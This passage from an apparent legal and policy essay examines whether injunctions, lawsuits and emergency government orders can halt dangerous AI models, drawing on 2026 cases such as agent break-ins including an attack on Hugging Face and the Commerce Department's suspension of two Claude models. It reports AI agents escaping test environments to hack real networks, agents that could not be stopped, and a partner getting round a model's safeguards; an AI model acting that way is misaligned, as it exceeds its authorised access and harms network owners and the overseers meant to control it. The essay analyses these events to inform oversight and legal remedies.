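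The freight company might do better by pointing to what it now spends on extra monitoring. In the alfalfa case, the Supreme Court accepted that growers had standing partly because the risk of stray pollen made them test their crops, even if no pollen arrived. But in 2013 the Court held that people cannot create standing by paying for precautions against a threat that is too speculative. To show that its threat is not too speculative, the freight company would need to know how often the developer's tests leak, and the developer holds that evidence.

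The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue for damages and an injunction. The Act mostly forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, but here the developer had told its agent to attack a simulated network. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers who discuss the July break-ins in *AI Gone Rogue*, treat it as an open question whether a company is exposed to liability when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

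California law is more favorable to claimants. In September 2026 a legal nonprofit called LASST sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's computer crime statute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". But LASST still has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the computers or caused the access. Each earlier escape by a developer's agents will make it harder for the developer to claim that it did not know.

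Even a strong hacking claim does not support the order the freight company wants. In 2000 a federal judge in California granted eBay a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge, whose software kept collecting data from eBay's site after eBay had tried to block it. The order kept the software off eBay's computers but did not shut it down. The freight company likewise has a right to keep intruders out of its own network, but the hacking laws do not forbid a developer to run an untested model. The Supreme Court made a broader order harder to get in June 2025, when it held, in litigation over birthright citizenship, that federal judges may not give claimants more relief than they need. The developer could offer to keep its agents off the freight company's network and argue that this was enough.

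**Irreparable harm.** Damages would cover the clean-up costs. The leak of customer records is irreparable, but halting the model would not undo it, so the company would have to show that another leak was likely. Its lawyers might add that the next target could be a hospital or a power grid. A congressional report quoted in the bacteria case called such dangers "low probability, high consequence". A 1% chance of an attack that cost $50 billion would mean an expected loss of $500 million, a good reason to spend heavily on prevention. But under *Winter* the harm must be likely, and a 1% chance is not enough. The sliding scale that western courts still use would not help, because it allows a weaker legal claim but still requires that injury be likely.

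The most serious obstacle to using injunctions against catastrophic risks is that a judge must first ask whether the harm will probably happen and only then compare its size with the defendant's losses. The judge may therefore never weigh the size of a very large but unlikely disaster.

**Hardship and the public interest.** Under an injunction, the developer would lose sales and its customers would lose a tool they rely on. When Anthropic had to withdraw a model in June 2026, it objected that the product had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Berkeley scientists had no customers when the judge stopped them. A claimant therefore has the best chance of an injunction before release, and an accident during testing can provide an opportunity to seek one. According to City & State PA (2026), the July tests included a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Delaying that model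 would have harmed the public much less than withdrawing ChatGPT.

The public interest could favour either side. A model that can hack threatens networks, but defenders also use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Courts would probably give the federal government's opinion a lot of weight, as the Supreme Court did with the Navy's in *Winter*.

The freight company would probably not get the worldwide halt it wants. A judge might grant a narrower order that barred the developer from running hacking tests on machines connected to the internet, required an outsider to check that each test was isolated, and made the developer preserve its records. Such a use condition may well address the danger better than a pause, because the break-in came from a test and withdrawing the public version could leave the internal tests running.

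California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is already seeking similar orders. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order the company to change its business practices. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) adds that he is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

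Bonta has a stronger position than the freight company, partly because he does not have to prove that agents will attack any particular business again. When a California public body is likely to prove that a defendant violated a statute that provides for injunctions, the state's courts also presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI could show that fairly easily if Bonta asked the court to close ChatGPT, but it would have difficulty doing so if he asked only for safer tests.

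### Copies, hosts and new versions

A federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps them evade it. Other people with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not be bound. Weights fit in ordinary files, so the effect of the order depends on who has them.

| Who holds the weights | Would the US order reach them? |
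|---|---|
| The developer, on its own servers in any country | Yes, because a court can order a party before it to act abroad |
| A cloud company that runs the model for the developer | Probably, once it knows of the order |
| A business that downloaded published weights before the order | No, unless the claimant sues it too |
| A thief, or a foreign laboratory with no US presence | In practice, no |

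An injunction could work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but hardly at all against one that anyone has been able to download. A judge could order the developer to take down the published files, but existing copies would keep working.

The developer might also retrain the halted model slightly and sell it under a new name. Hornbeck's injunction gave it little protection against a replacement that the order did not cover. A judge could write the order to include later versions and anything derived from the weights, but injunctions have to be specific, and vague ones are hard to enforce. Perez notes that the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a dispute between Apple and Epic Games over whether a company can be in contempt for breaching the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention what it did.

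Courts have had more success when they acted against an intermediary that many people depend on. In 2010 a US court let Microsoft cut off the web domains that unidentified criminals used to control a network of hijacked computers. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove a company's sites from search results worldwide, while the European Union's top court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. For AI, the equivalent intermediaries are cloud companies. An order against them would reach the computers they rent out but not the ones that a foreign laboratory owns.

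### What the Commerce Department did in an evening

The US government has already stopped two AI models much faster than any court could have. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Because of this order, Anthropic took both models offline within hours. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

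The government never published its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says it was probably export control law, which lets the department tell a company by letter that it now needs a licence, without a public consultation or hearing first. He thinks this law plausibly covers a model's weights, but doubts it covers customers who only use the model over the internet, since export controls have not traditionally applied to that.

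The two sides disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had got round the model's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. A judge would have tested both accounts before, or at least soon after, ordering a worldwide stop.

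Nobody did so. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Critics objected to both the lack of process and the effects. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the defenders it was meant to help. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for any American laboratory whenever a flaw is found.

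Anthropic does not oppose such a power in principle. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The June directive was faster than a court but provided little of that protection. A company that wanted to challenge it would have had less chance of success than the Gulf drillers, because the export control statute exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

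### Do lawsuits slow dangerous technology?

Supporters of litigation can point out that it makes agencies do work they had skipped. NIH had covered the spread of altered bacteria in one sentence until a court required more. In 1985 another judge found the US Army's assessment of a planned germ-testing facility "conclusory" and said it failed to identify the environmental concerns, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985). A regulator that expects a suit will probably prepare more carefully, and the Environmental Protection Agency's victory in 1986 may be a sign of this.

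Lawsuits also let claimants legally require a company to produce documents, which a letter cannot do. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records that fifteen states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency after the Hugging Face attack. California now accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). But much of what the public knows about the attack came from OpenAI's technical report and from outside investigators, a month before LASST sued. Lawsuits are likely to matter most when a company refuses to disclose such information.

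Wilf-Townsend thinks courts are too slow to guide the industry. While The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI moved slowly through the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion. The AI investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for that year fell between the yearly economic outputs of Sweden and Argentina. Judges hesitate to rule against investments this large when the law could support either side, so delay helps companies that are already building. He adds that delay can also discourage the use of AI, for example when hospitals avoid useful systems because nobody knows who would be liable for their mistakes.

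His account fits copyright cases better than emergencies. The judge in the bacteria case acted a week before the planned experiment, and Anthropic quickly won its first injunction against the Pentagon. Heavy investment does not always prevent an injunction either. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, although the dam was almost complete and had cost over $50 million. The Endangered Species Act forbade the government to destroy the fish's habitat, and the justices held that they had no discretion to weigh the money already spent. Congress exempted the dam the next year. Wilf-Townsend's warning therefore applies mainly where the law is unclear, as it is for most of what AI developers do.

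A failed lawsuit may also leave the operator better off. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police could announce a court victory, although the judges had ruled only that its policy was clear enough. Within months it announced fixed cameras for the West End. Hunt's case against OpenAI likewise ended without any finding about safety, but the company's lawyers can cite the ruling against the next claimant who fears AI. The danger is greatest when the claimant has a weak case or asks for too much, because the public hears that the operator won but rarely hears why.

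This harm is hard to measure. The London force had kept its cameras running throughout the case and might have expanded anyway. Defeats can also persuade legislators to act. In 1994, eleven years after the Supreme Court ruled against Lyons, Congress allowed the Justice Department to seek injunctions against police forces with a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. This followed a national outcry over the police beating of Rodney King, so the lost case was at most part of the reason.

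Perez argues that the power to stop AI has to exist before the emergency. His best example is aviation, where the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had formally established the cause. The regulator let the aircraft fly again only after airlines had made specified repairs. It could do this because Congress had given it the authority long before. Courts mostly act after harm has happened, and Perez considers them least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than a judge can hear evidence.

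Perez makes a strong case for acting quickly, but the June directive shows that an agency can use the power to do so without giving reasons. Courts could still review such orders afterwards, as they did with the drilling moratorium. The obstacle is also sometimes technical rather than legal. In Perez's own count of AI incidents, there was no technical means of stopping most of the systems that pursued goals with little supervision.

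### What legislators could change

Claimants would benefit most from a legal duty that developers must meet before running a dangerous model. The judges in the bacteria case did not have to predict an ecological disaster, because NIH had not done the study. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deployment and fine developers that did not comply. If it became law, a judge could ask whether the developer had completed the tests, which is much easier to answer than whether the model might attack a power grid. But the law would also have to cover hazardous internal tests, because the July agents were still in testing and a duty that begins at public release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

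Legislators could also expand who can sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the same month, would treat AI systems as products and let the federal government, state attorneys general and injured people sue. People like Hunt would still need a real injury to sue in federal court. Attorneys general are therefore more promising claimants when the harm has not yet happened, though state legislatures can let others sue in state court.

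A statute can also change what a judge weighs. Tellico shows that a court can enforce a flat prohibition despite sunk costs, though Congress may then exempt the project. A milder rule could require judges to consider both the probability and the size of a possible disaster when a public authority asks for a halt. Developers would reasonably object that almost any new model could then face a lawsuit over an imagined catastrophe. Requiring evidence from an independent tester would partly answer this objection.

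Two other bills concern the government's power more than the courts'. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet, closing the gap that Rozenshtein sees in the June directive. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced that July. Perez, who thinks stopping AI requires legal authority as well as a technical mechanism, examined forty legal and policy documents on AI from several countries and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system could resume. He wants developers and hosts to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where it can be halted, and public authorities to have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on.

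The Clean Air Act suggests how such a power could remain subject to a judge. In an emergency, the regulator can order a polluter to stop at once, but the order lapses after sixty days unless the regulator goes to court. A sixty-day limit would have made no difference to Anthropic, which had its models back in less than three weeks. For a product that businesses use every day, the limit would have to be only days, and the government would need its evidence ready when it sent the letter.
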